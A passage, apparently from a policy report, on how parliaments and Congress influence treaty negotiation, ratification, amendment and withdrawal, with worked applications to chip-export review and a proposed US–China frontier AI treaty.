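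The House of Lords has less power over treaties than the Commons. It has objected to only one, the Rwanda treaty, voting 214 to 171 to ask the government not to ratify it until the promised safeguards were working. The government ratified it three months later.

Parliamentary committees have proposed a guaranteed debate when a committee asks for one, and a compulsory Commons vote on the most important treaties. Either would be an improvement, although a government with a secure majority would win nearly every vote. A compulsory vote would at least make the government's own MPs go on record and stop ministers from getting a treaty through by leaving it off the timetable.

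The 2015 US review law for Iran normally gives Congress 30 days to vote on disapproval, or 60 if the text arrives in the summer. The president can veto a disapproval because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 against congressional measures that bypass the president, as East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) explains. In June 2026 both houses passed such a measure to end the war with Iran, by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate. Its enforceability was disputed, and American airstrikes continued in July.

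The 2015 law came up again that June, when Trump announced an interim agreement with Iran. Senators in both parties demanded a review, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). According to Executive Functions, the law probably would not matter much, since it covers only agreements about Iran's nuclear programme and could at most have delayed sanctions relief. The truce had effectively collapsed by about 9 July, judging by The Straits Times' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, so a 30-day review would not have finished even if it had begun on the day of the announcement.

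### Chip exports and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress have proposed similar reviews for exports of advanced AI chips. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced in the House of Representatives, would require the Commerce Department to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licensed a sale to China or another listed country. The department would have to name the buyer and certify that the chips would not help that country's armed forces. Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

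The deadline in this bill is harder to meet than the one in the Iran law. Congress would have to enact its resolution within the 30 days, and the president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto it. That leaves less than three weeks for both houses to pass the resolution and then override the veto. The Iran law adds days for each of these steps.

Even this veto may be dropped. The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the certifications and the 30-day wait but left out the joint resolution. A House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, put it back. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the measure was in the Senate's annual defence bill. The announcement listed certifications among the measure's main provisions, but no blocking vote. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher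 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had cleared the Act for the final defence bill, whose text was due within days. If that text omits the blocking vote, Congress will receive more information about chip sales but no new way to stop one.

Congress could still block any sale by passing an ordinary law. A blocking clause helps mainly by making the administration wait and, in the original House bill, by speeding up the vote.

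The Act's outright ban would go further, forbidding licences for the most powerful chips for at least 18 months in the version Eastland describes. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, argues that a review would adapt better to changing technology, and that a ban may outlast the reasons for it. That is a fair point about technology, but the two rules also leave a president with very different bargaining power. A president who wanted to offer China advanced chips in return for limits on AI training could go ahead under a review rule with the support of just over a third of one house, but under a ban would first need Congress to change the law.

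### Why few rejections prove little

Khawam's account of arms sales shows that a record of votes can understate Congress's influence. Since the 1970s, presidents have had to notify Congress of major arms sales, and members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block them. None has stopped a sale. But the State Department also sends Congress an informal notice, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal one. If the chair or senior opposition member of a relevant committee objects, the department generally holds the sale back until it has dealt with the objection. The count of resolutions leaves out sales that officials change or abandon at this stage.

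These informal holds depend on the executive's goodwill. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, and the committee had no legal way to enforce its hold.

The same problem affects treaties. Two governments might each want to conclude 100 treaties. One parliament would approve them all. The other would reject 20, but its government guesses which and drops them. Both parliaments then approve every treaty they receive, although the second has prevented 20. If its government mistakenly submits one of those 20, the record shows one rejection. Rejections therefore measure how often governments misjudge parliament, and are little evidence of how much parliament would tolerate.

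The European cases fit this pattern. The Parliament rejected the bank-data agreement ten weeks after gaining its veto, when governments had little experience of how it would behave. A parliament should need to reject fewer agreements once its powers and opinions are well known.

Abandoned treaties provide some evidence that presidents anticipate the Senate's opposition. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it had no chance of approval. The Senate has rejected only about 20 treaties since 1789. According to a 2001 Congressional Research Service study, presidents withdrew at least 85 others because the Senate had not acted on them. Some of those may have stalled because of neglect or changed circumstances, so researchers would need to check the reason for each.

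A change in parliament's powers makes a better test. The Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over agreements on trade and policing but not over agreements on foreign and security policy. If governments anticipate rejection, EU negotiating positions on trade and policing should have moved towards the Parliament's known demands after December 2009, while positions on foreign and security policy should not have moved in the same way. If the Parliament simply approves whatever governments negotiate, neither should have moved. Ripoll Servent's comparison of the two bank-data negotiations partly provides such a test, since the same institutions negotiated twice within a year. But it is a single case, and rests partly on 12 interviews with participants who may have exaggerated their own influence.

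Elections offer another test when they change parliament but leave the executive in place, as the US midterms of November 2026 did. If an administration takes Congress seriously, the treaty terms it seeks should shift towards what the new majority will accept. Researchers would also have to count non-binding instruments, because a president who sends fewer treaties to a hostile Senate may be pursuing the same policies through those instead. The drop in treaties would show that the Senate had influence only if the president had given up on the policies.

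### Conditions for a frontier AI treaty

A parliament can attach a condition without breaking a treaty if its government could meet the condition and still do everything it has promised other countries. MIRI's draft treaty between the United States and China provides several examples.

The Senate could require Congress to vote before the United States attacks a foreign data centre. The draft permits such attacks but does not require them, so this condition would not breach the treaty, although it might make the threat of attack a weaker deterrent. The Senate could also require the American member of the Executive Council to explain each decision to a committee, in closed session if necessary. This condition would have to be limited to America's own votes and reasons, because rules on shared intelligence might prevent the member from revealing what China had supplied.

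An exemption for training by the US armed forces would fail the test. China would either refuse a limit that its main rival had escaped or demand the same exemption. A higher threshold for American companies would have the same effect. A statement that running a finished model does not count as training would probably be harmless if China agreed, but it would reopen the talks if China disagreed. Negotiators could find out by showing China the statement before the vote.

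A condition on inspections could do the most damage while seeming reasonable. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, on the condition that samples taken by inspectors in the United States would not leave the country for testing. The next year, Congress passed a statute that also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow. Many senators would want the same right for data centres that do military work. If China claimed it too, each country could keep inspectors out of the facilities that most worried the other.

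## Can parliaments shape a deal before it is signed?

Negotiators can accommodate a parliament's demand much more easily during the talks than after signing, when they would have to reopen the treaty. During the talks, for instance, China could agree to exempt American military data centres from inspection and ask for something in return. Some parliaments therefore give negotiators instructions in advance, and others insist on being told enough to object before the treaty is signed.

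| System | What parliament learns | When | Can it bind the negotiators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish European Affairs Committee | The government's position on important EU proposals | Usually shortly before ministers meet | Yes, politically |
| Finnish Grand Committee | The proposal, the government's position and the views of specialist committees | Soon after the proposal appears | Yes, politically, but a minister can depart from the instructions and explain why |
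| European Parliament | The mandate, the drafts and the progress of treaty talks | At every stage | No |
| German Bundestag | Drafts and government positions on EU matters | As early as possible | No, but the government must take its opinion into account |
| US trade promotion authority | The administration's aims, the drafts and the final text | From 90 days before the talks until after signature | No, but Congress can withdraw the promised vote |
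| US Senate Arms Control Observer Group | What negotiators say in private briefings | During the talks | No |

### Instructions before each meeting

Within weeks of Denmark joining the European Economic Community in January 1973, its agriculture minister came home from Brussels with a deal on pork prices that most parties in parliament would not accept. In *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective*, Lotte Rickers Olesen, then the Danish parliament's representative in Brussels, traces the Danish mandate system to this dispute. She explains that ministers needed a way to discover such opposition before they committed the country.

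Under the rule that followed, the government presents its position to the European Affairs Committee before important negotiations and negotiates on that basis unless a majority objects. Schymik (2008) notes in *Der Europaausschuss des dänischen Folketing* that the rule was a compromise from the start, because it promised to protect both parliament's influence and the government's freedom to negotiate.

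The ministry first sends the committee notes on the proposal, and the minister often sounds out the parties in private. At the meeting, the minister presents the position orally and answers questions. The committee does not vote. The chair treats each party's spokesperson as speaking for all the party's seats, so a mandate can be refused only by parties that together hold at least 90 of the 179 seats. There are about 60 mandate requests a year, according to eu.dk, the parliament's EU information site.

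The system constrains ministers because Danish governments usually lack a majority. Rittelmeyer (2025) explains in *The Danish Parliament and EU affairs* that a government can stay in office as long as no majority opposes it. Olesen counted only eight months of majority government between 1973 and early 2022. A minister who ignored the committee would probably face the same hostile majority when the agreement needed a Danish law. Under a majority coalition, such as the one that took office in December 2022, the committee can refuse a mandate only if the governing parties split.

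Finke and Melzer (2012), in *Parliamentary scrutiny of EU law proposals in Denmark*, studied which proposals led to a negotiating mandate between 2006 and 2008. Parties whose votes the government needed tended to ask for a mandate when they feared that ministers would collude with foreign governments against them. Coalition partners also used mandates to control the minister in charge. Ministers sometimes wanted a mandate too, when most Danish parties agreed but most other governments took the opposite view. This fits Schelling's idea that negotiators can gain from having less freedom to make concessions.

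The committee rarely has to refuse a mandate. Schymik thinks it has more influence through its conversations with ministers, who would rather adjust their position than lose. But ministers often come to it too late, when officials in Brussels may have settled nearly everything. In 2006 the committee required ministers to come before Denmark fixed its position, and to return if a proposal changed fundamentally, according to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*. Fifteen years later the EU Reform Group, an expert panel the committee had appointed, still found in *The Danish Parliament in Europe* that the committee entered the process "much too late" and that parliament had only minimal influence on EU legislation. Olesen adds that in practice each party sends one member, who has to follow everything.

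Danish prime ministers do not need a mandate for EU summits, on the reasoning that summits do not pass legislation. They brief the committee before and after, but never ask for its approval. The exemption covers the meetings at which heads of government gain most. The mandate system applies only to EU business. For other major foreign policy decisions, the Danish constitution requires the government to consult a separate committee, which cannot refuse a mandate. If Denmark joined AI talks outside the EU, parliament would have to rely on that weaker right or pass a resolution.

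Between 1982 and 1988, a majority in the Danish parliament repeatedly used such resolutions to instruct a centre-right minority government to dissent from NATO's nuclear policy, including the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. The government complied by adding footnotes to NATO statements. Parliament controlled what Denmark said, but NATO still deployed the missiles.

Finland's system deals better with the problem of timing. The constitution requires the government to send parliament any EU proposal that would fall within parliament's powers if it were a domestic law. Specialist committees examine the proposal first, and the Grand Committee then tells the government what position to take. Ministers return to the committee before the vote in Brussels, and the prime minister must report before and after summits. The instructions have no legal force, but a minister who departs from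 them has to justify doing so to a committee that will soon examine the next proposal.

Finnish governments usually have a majority, so open conflict with parliament is rare. In late 2011, however, parliament's constitutional committee objected to a plan to let the euro area's permanent rescue fund take urgent decisions by an 85 per cent majority. Finland was too small to block decisions under that rule. The government negotiated changes while the treaty was still a draft, and the final text limited the scope of the procedure. If the committee had objected after signature, every other euro country would have had to agree to reopen the treaty.

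### The right to know in time

The European Parliament can't instruct the EU's negotiators, so it has concentrated on finding out what they are doing. Thym describes a series of informal promises, beginning in 1964, that the Parliament could debate some agreements before talks began, stay in contact with the negotiators and hear the result in confidence before signature. But in 2005 the Council announced that it did not consider itself bound by the latest version of these promises, which the Parliament had agreed with the Commission.

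The Lisbon Treaty replaced these promises with a legal duty in 2009. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the other institutions to inform the Parliament immediately and fully at every stage of treaty-making. In July 2011 the EU signed an agreement with Mauritius on handing over suspected pirates, and the Council did not send the Parliament the text until October, after publishing it in the EU's official journal. The Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision in 2014, holding that the duty applied even though the agreement concerned foreign and security policy, where the Parliament has no veto.

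A second ruling, in 2016, dealt with a similar agreement with Tanzania. The Council had told the Parliament that talks were starting and, two years later, that they were over. The Court held that the Council should also have kept the Parliament informed during the talks and shown it the draft text, so that it could check the legal basis and express a view. In both cases the judges kept the agreement in force because cancelling it would have disrupted operations against piracy, so the Parliament established its right without changing either agreement. The rulings would matter more for a frontier AI treaty, because governments that presented it as pure security policy could avoid the Parliament's consent but would still have to show it the drafts.

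The German constitution gives the Bundestag a similar right to early information about EU affairs, and the Constitutional Court ruled on its scope in June 2012. The government had received a draft treaty for the rescue fund in early April 2011 but had not sent it to the Bundestag until mid-May. The judges held that the right applied because the fund was so closely connected to the EU's own work, rejecting the government's argument that the fund was an ordinary international treaty outside EU law. They ruled that the government must inform members early enough for them to influence its position, and normally in writing. The government may still keep its internal discussions private until it has reached a position.

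By the same reasoning, the Bundestag could probably demand early drafts of an AI treaty that affected the EU's AI Act, even if governments negotiated it outside the EU. German law also lets the Bundestag adopt an opinion that the government must use as a basis for negotiation, although the government can depart from it for important foreign policy reasons. Such opinions are uncommon, partly because the governing parties seldom want to embarrass their own ministers. Information is most useful to a parliament that can also refuse consent, as the European Parliament could in the second round of talks on bank data.

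### Objectives and observers in the United States

Congress has tried to influence trade agreements by offering presidents a bargain. Under trade promotion authority, which Congress created in 1974 and last renewed in 2015, Congress sets negotiating objectives and the president promises to consult it. In return, both houses vote on the result by a deadline and without amendments. Foreign governments are then more willing to make their final concessions, because Congress cannot rewrite the deal afterwards.

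Under the 2015 law, which expired in 2021, the president had to notify Congress 90 days before starting talks and publish specific objectives 30 days before. During the talks, any member of Congress could read the drafts. The president then had to give 90 days' notice before signing and publish the text 60 days before. After the administration submitted the bill to carry out the agreement, Congress had at most 90 working days to vote.

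The objectives do not legally bind the president, and many are vague enough to fit almost any agreement. Congress has never voted down a deal under this procedure, but it has sometimes forced changes. After Democrats won both houses in 2006, they refused to consider four pending agreements without stronger rules on labour and the environment. In May 2007 the Bush administration accepted their terms. Peru and Colombia had already signed and had to agree to amendments, while Panama and South Korea signed texts that included the changes. In 2008 President Bush submitted the Colombian agreement against the wishes of House leaders. The House removed the deadline for a vote, and Congress did not approve the deal until 2011.

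In 2007 the threat of losing a vote did more to shape the deal than the official objectives Congress had written in 2002. The bargain also depends on the president needing legislation. Most trade agreements require changes to tariffs or other laws, so the president has good reason to consult Congress extensively in return for a guaranteed vote. A cap on commercial AI training would probably need a statute too, and Congress could offer similar terms. But it would have little to offer a president who wanted only an unwritten understanding on military AI.

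Senate leaders tried a looser arrangement for nuclear treaties, which needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Three agreements with the Soviet Union from the 1970s had stalled there, so in January 1985 the leaders of both parties created the Arms Control Observer Group. Its members travelled to Geneva, where new talks opened that March. The American delegation briefed them confidentially, and they met Soviet negotiators informally but did not take part in the negotiations.

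The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the first START treaty by 93 to 6 in 1992. The observers probably helped, since senators from both parties could vouch for terms they had followed for years, and negotiators could learn early which terms the Senate would reject. Their effect is hard to judge because relations with Moscow were also improving and Republican presidents had negotiated both treaties. The Senate still had the group, with a broader remit and a new name, when it rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, so having observers does not guarantee approval.

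### Did difficult parliaments get better terms?

The most systematic evidence comes from the talks on the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, which revised the EU's rules. Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty in a referendum in 1992, so every government knew that ratification could fail.

*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) used a record of the 15 governments' positions on 79 issues, nearly all of them proposals for closer integration. Hug and König identified the party whose votes would decide ratification in each country and estimated its views from an opinion poll of its supporters. Seven governments, including those of Britain, Denmark, France and Germany, preferred the existing rules to the full package. The negotiators kept the existing rules on 39 of the issues, and all 15 governments then preferred the treaty to no treaty.

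Some governments gained more from these cuts than others. Hug and König measured how much closer the final treaty was to each government's wishes than the full package had been, counting one point for each issue. Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75, although the two governments started with fairly similar views. A government gained about 12 points for each policy area in which both it and the decisive party at home preferred existing rules, and about 6 for each area in which only one of them did.

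Putnam would predict this pattern, but the measure exaggerates it. A government gained a point whenever a proposal it disliked was dropped, so Denmark's score could rise even when Britain alone had forced the proposal out. The estimates also cover only 15 countries and give a minor clause on tourism the same weight as one on defence. In addition, a party's leaders may not share its supporters' views.

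In *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, König and Slapin (2004) extended the data to proposals on EU institutions and looked at disagreements between governments and parliaments. They expected a parliament opposed to further integration to help a government only if that government wanted somewhat less integration than most others. Such a government could cite its parliament when resisting ambitious proposals and still obtain the modest changes it wanted. A very enthusiastic government would want more than it could get approved at home, so the same parliament would only hold it back.

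The results broadly agree. Austria, Denmark and Finland had the favourable combination in at least one policy area, and the treaty was fairly close to their positions. The French, Italian and Dutch governments were more enthusiastic and faced similar opposition at home, and the treaty was further from what they wanted. Sweden also had the unfavourable combination but did well anyway.

König and Slapin also modelled the talks as a contest in which the side that can wait longer gets more. They assumed that obstacles at home make a government more patient. Finland had obstacles in five of six policy areas and the European Parliament had none, so the model predicts that a deal between them would fall 83 per cent of the way from the Parliament's position to Finland's. On policy questions, the best version of this model missed the actual treaty by 0.70 units on their map of positions, compared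 with 1.24 for the best version of a model without national parliaments. On institutional questions it did slightly worse than the other model, missing by 1.09 units compared with 1.01. National parliaments therefore help to explain only part of the treaty.

Very few countries had a divided government of either kind, and much of the favourable evidence comes from Denmark. Under Danish rules, the treaty needed approval by either five-sixths of parliament or a referendum. König and Slapin acknowledge that other governments may have made concessions because they feared Danish voters.

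Negotiators do not always scale a treaty back after ratification trouble. For the EU's next major treaty revision, governments asked a convention that included members of national parliaments to prepare a draft. The governments changed little in the draft and signed the treaty in 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected it. Finke, in *Governmental Positions on European Treaty Reforms*, notes that some governments signed even though they preferred the existing treaty. Involving parliamentarians early had produced an ambitious text but did not ensure that every country would ratify it.

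These studies concern expected ratification votes rather than mandates, so they do not show that instructing a minister improves the terms. They also mainly cover parliaments that wanted less cooperation. When every government has a veto, a parliament that dislikes a proposal can help to remove it. A parliament that wanted stricter limits on AI than other countries would be in a much weaker position. It could threaten to reject a weak treaty, but the threat would be credible only if it preferred no treaty to a weak one.

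### Secrecy, rigidity and deadlock

Governments object that a mandate reveals their bargaining position. In the earlier numerical example, parliament would accept a rule of up to 60 but the leader hoped for 55. If foreign governments learned parliament's limit, they would hold out for 60. The original Danish system reduced this risk by having ministers present their position orally and members keep it confidential. Most committee meetings have been open since 2006, which makes it easier for voters to follow the committee but harder for a minister to discuss fallback positions there.

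A parliament can publish its firm limits and discuss possible concessions in a closed session. In Finland, the parliamentary committee itself decides, after hearing the government, whether its members must keep information about international negotiations secret. This is better than letting ministers decide alone, since they may want to hide a concession from the public as well as from foreign governments. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2014, when it ruled that the Council could not withhold a legal opinion on the bank-data talks without explaining how disclosure might harm negotiations.

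Confidential information can leak from governments as well as from parliaments. Leaks of national positions complicated the Council of Europe's talks on AI, in which parliaments played little part. But a leak of intelligence about another country's data centres could do serious damage, so it may be practical to share it only with a small group of members who have security clearance.

One weakness of small groups is that they may exclude most elected members. In 2011 the Bundestag let a panel of nine members approve urgent or confidential measures by the eurozone's temporary rescue fund. The Constitutional Court struck down most of this arrangement in February 2012 because it deprived the other members of their say over the budget. The court let the panel approve only the fund's purchases of government bonds on the market, because publicity could defeat their purpose.

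The members may also lack the expertise to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a handful of legislators briefed on a secret US surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it without consulting staff or outside experts. Members briefed on AI models would have the same difficulty, so any cleared group would need technical staff with the same clearance. The group should also be able to tell the full parliament whether it supports the government's position, even when it cannot say why.

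Rigid mandates are a more serious problem. Suppose our parliament would accept any rule up to 60 and the foreign governments any rule above 40, but our parliament forbids its negotiator to go above 45 and the foreign parliaments forbid theirs to go below 50. Any rule between 40 and 60 would have passed a final vote, but together the mandates exclude them all. The problem grows with the number of countries. If each of 20 parliaments independently has a 5 per cent chance of issuing a mandate that excludes the eventual compromise, the probability that at least one does so is 64 per cent.

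The usual solution is to let negotiators return for new instructions, as Danish ministers can. This takes time, but in the example either side could break the deadlock by moving five points. Parliaments can also give negotiators a range, or state a purpose and leave the method open. The EU's Court of Justice has limited how tightly the Council itself can control talks. In 2015 it struck down part of a mandate for emissions trading talks with Australia because that part let a Council committee set detailed positions that would bind the Commission.

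### A mandate for frontier AI talks

A mandate for frontier AI talks would be most useful on questions of principle, which members of parliament can judge without knowing what rivals will offer. It should be much less specific about technical figures, especially at the start.

| Subject | What parliament could require | What it should leave to negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which dangers the treaty must reduce | The mix of training limits, tests and inspections |
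| Participants | The countries that must join before limits take effect | The order in which others join |
| Training limits | A range, and reasons for the final figure | The figure itself |
| Armed forces | Whether the limits cover military training | How to verify this without exposing other secrets |
| Inspections | Equal rights for each side, and protection for companies' code | The technology and the timetable |
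| Use of force | A vote in parliament before any attack | How to respond to lesser breaches |
| Publication | Public reports, with narrow exceptions | Which details would expose an intelligence source |
| Legal form | A binding text that comes back to parliament for approval | Minor technical arrangements |

The range for training limits matters because AI will keep advancing during negotiations. At the rate of progress cited earlier, a limit chosen at the start of two years of talks would be far too loose by the end. A mandate could instead describe the AI abilities that worry parliament and require negotiators to justify the final limit with evidence from independent testers.

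A parliament might reasonably insist that both the United States and China accept the same limits, but if it required every country with a large data centre to do so, one slow government could block the treaty. It could also name the concessions that would oblige negotiators to return for new instructions, such as an exemption for one side's armed forces. It should keep its ranking of those concessions secret, because the other side would otherwise start by asking for the ones parliament minds least and offer less for them.

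Congress could combine such a mandate with the bargain it has used for trade. It would promise a vote in both houses without amendments, and the president would promise to pursue Congress's objectives, share drafts with a cleared group and publish the text 60 days before signing. To become law, this bargain would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A president would have reason to sign only if the planned treaty needed new legislation, or if China refused to make large concessions without assurance that Congress would support the deal. China might well want that assurance, since several recent American agreements did not survive a change of president.

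## Who controls the rules that change after ratification?

A parliament that approves a frontier AI treaty votes on numerical limits that would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 10²³ after two years and to 10²² after a little over four to keep excluding equally capable models. Within five years, the ban in MIRI's draft treaty might have to cover training that the original text left unrestricted.

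The limit on unsupervised chips would shrink too. The draft sets it at 16 H100s, partly to spare hobbyists, but after two years at the same rate, an equivalent rule would exempt only one chip.

Actual progress could be slower, because the draft also bans much of the research that drives it. But progress can also come in jumps, possibly with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

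The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. That seems more often than necessary in ordinary times, because at the rate above a fixed limit loosens by only about 20 per cent in two months.

Domestic rules on AI also leave revisions to officials. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives the task to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. President Biden's executive order gave it to the commerce secretary. But a legislature acting alone can take back a power it delegated by statute, though not one it delegated by treaty.

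### How the MIRI draft would change its limits

Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical staff would test new models and use the results to propose changes to the training thresholds, the size of unsupervised chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research. The United States and China could each veto a change in the Executive Council. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The draft leaves open whether the same change could then be reimposed for another 30 days.

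The staff could also exempt uses they considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main training limit. Either Council member could veto these exemptions too.

Changes to the articles themselves would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. Other governments could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would be free to ignore their recommendations. A country might join because the research ban was narrow and later find that the United States and China had widened it. Its parliament could complain to its government, but neither would have a vote on the change.

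Congress would be better placed because the Senate, when approving the treaty, could require the US member of the Council not to agree to any amendment until the Senate had voted on it. This would not breach the treaty, since any member may refuse an amendment.

A veto is less useful to a legislature that wants stricter limits. If China refused to lower the training threshold, the limit would become looser every year without anyone voting to loosen it. Congress could pass a stricter limit for American companies, but Chinese companies would not have to follow it.

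### Amendments that every country must ratify

Existing treaties offer several other ways to change the rules. The most demanding is to treat each amendment like a new treaty, as in the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024). Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties can propose an amendment. If the Committee of Ministers approves the text, it takes effect 30 days after every party has accepted it. If a country requires its parliament to approve amendments, that parliament can therefore block one for all parties.

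This rule suits a convention of general principles, but it would be a poor way to update a computing threshold, because one slow parliament could delay a change that all the others had approved.

The AI convention can also develop without formal amendments. The Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret and apply it, and no parliament has to approve the recommendations. The recommendations do not change the text, though regulators and courts may follow them. Each party must also report to the Conference on how it applies the convention to public bodies and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. A parliament could ask to debate the report before the government sends it, but the convention does not give it a right to that debate.

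The declarations on private companies are even easier to change, because a government can amend its own at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's secretary general. Norway has promised to apply the convention's obligations to companies, but a later Norwegian government could switch to "other appropriate measures" this way unless Norwegian law prevented it. A parliament that approves the convention because of such a declaration should require the government to return to parliament before changing the declaration.

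### Amendments that take effect unless someone objects

Amendments to shipping treaties also used to require governments' explicit acceptance, and governments were so slow to give it that a series of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea never took effect. The 1974 convention that replaced it introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object in time. Governments usually have between one and two years to object to a new technical rule. If more than a third of them object, or if the objectors together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping, the rule fails for everyone. Otherwise, it takes effect for all governments except those that objected.

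The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, have a similar procedure. The World Health Assembly, in which every member of the World Health Organization has a vote, adopts an amendment, and governments then have ten months to reject it. A rejection exempts only the country that sends it. Phelan and Gostin (2025), two specialists in global health law, see the latest amendments as evidence that the assembly has broad power to adopt rules that bind countries unless they opt out.

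The assembly adopted those amendments in June 2024. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, and they took effect for most other countries that September. According to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), the State Department and the health department sent the rejection. Congress did not vote on it. The administration could also have accepted the amendments without a vote in Congress, by letting the deadline pass.

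Tacit acceptance therefore gives parliament time to object but leaves the decision with the government. Parliament can change this by passing a law that bars the government from accepting an amendment by silence without parliament's approval. A 2022 amendment cut the period for objecting from 18 months to ten, which may be too short for such a law to work well. Four countries, including the Netherlands and New Zealand, rejected the cut.

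### Majority votes that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further by letting a majority bind governments that voted against a change. The current rules are in *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme. The parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification, normally six months after official notice.

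Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both adjustment and amendment at Copenhagen in November 1992. They adjusted the treaty to end most production of the main ozone-destroying gases in developed countries by 1996 instead of 2000, and passed an amendment to cover new substances, including the pesticide methyl bromide. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments bound all parties and took effect the following September. The amendment took effect in June 1994, after enough countries had ratified it.

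The voting rule also determines which countries' legislatures can influence changes. An earlier version of the Montreal Protocol's rule, which UNEP also publishes, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty with a similar requirement based on computing power would give most of the influence to the United States and China, and to any legislature that could control how they vote. The Protocol's current rule would give smaller countries more say.

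| Method | Who has to follow the change | What a national parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ratification, as in the AI convention | Nobody until every party accepts | Refuse, which blocks the change for everyone |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | Every party that does not object, unless enough object to stop it | Press its government to object |
| Opt-out in the health regulations | Every party that does not reject it | Press its government to reject it, for its own country only |
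| Majority adjustment in the ozone treaty | Every party, including those that voted no | Instruct its government before the vote |
| Council decision in the MIRI draft | Every party | Press for a veto, if its country is on the Council |

### Are later decisions law?

A change that binds a country internationally may still have no effect in its courts. The main American ruling on this is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a federal appeals case about methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil before planting. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical.

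The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called an extra meeting in March 2004, where they allowed 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from stocks. The parties also decided that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising new production. The Environmental Protection Agency authorised the full 7,659 tonnes anyway, although existing stocks seemed to be at least as large as the country's entire allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency.

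The judges ruled for the agency. They held that the parties' decisions were political commitments, which other governments could enforce through negotiation but American courts could not enforce. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, followed by a meeting where the parties agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They wrote that nobody would say the agreement on a speed limit had changed American law.

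The ruling protects Congress's authority from decisions made at international meetings, but here it mainly helped the executive. The agency kept the exemption the other countries had granted, and no court would enforce the conditions attached to it.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments", so the judges did not have to decide whether adjustments can become American law automatically. Congress had accepted adjustments in advance by defining the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include them, but the judges' constitutional concern might apply to them too. A week after the ruling, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, reported that commentators were already very interested in that part of the opinion.

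Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide itself. In 1998 it told the agency to follow the treaty's phase-out timetable as it stood on 21 October that year, and to move no faster. If the other countries later agreed to an earlier ban, American farmers would not have to comply until Congress changed the law.

Congress would have the same choice when it wrote a statute to carry out an AI treaty. It could require companies to obey the treaty's training limit "as revised", which would keep the law up to date but invite a constitutional challenge. It could instead write 10²⁴ into the statute. If the treaty's limit were later lowered, the new limit would then bind the United States but not its companies, and the country might break the treaty. A better option would be to have a federal agency adopt each new limit as a regulation, after public comment. Companies could then challenge the regulation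 in court, and Congress could overturn it by a joint resolution, subject to the president's veto.

### Leaving the treaty

A parliament that cannot stop a change can try to take the country out of the treaty. This is a crude remedy, because escaping one limit means giving up all the others. Withdrawal is easiest under the AI convention, where a notice sent on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

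US presidents can usually withdraw from a treaty without asking Congress. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end it. Congress has since protected one treaty, with a 2023 law that forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Executive Functions calls this a rare constraint and considers it lawful, but doubts anyone could enforce it in court.

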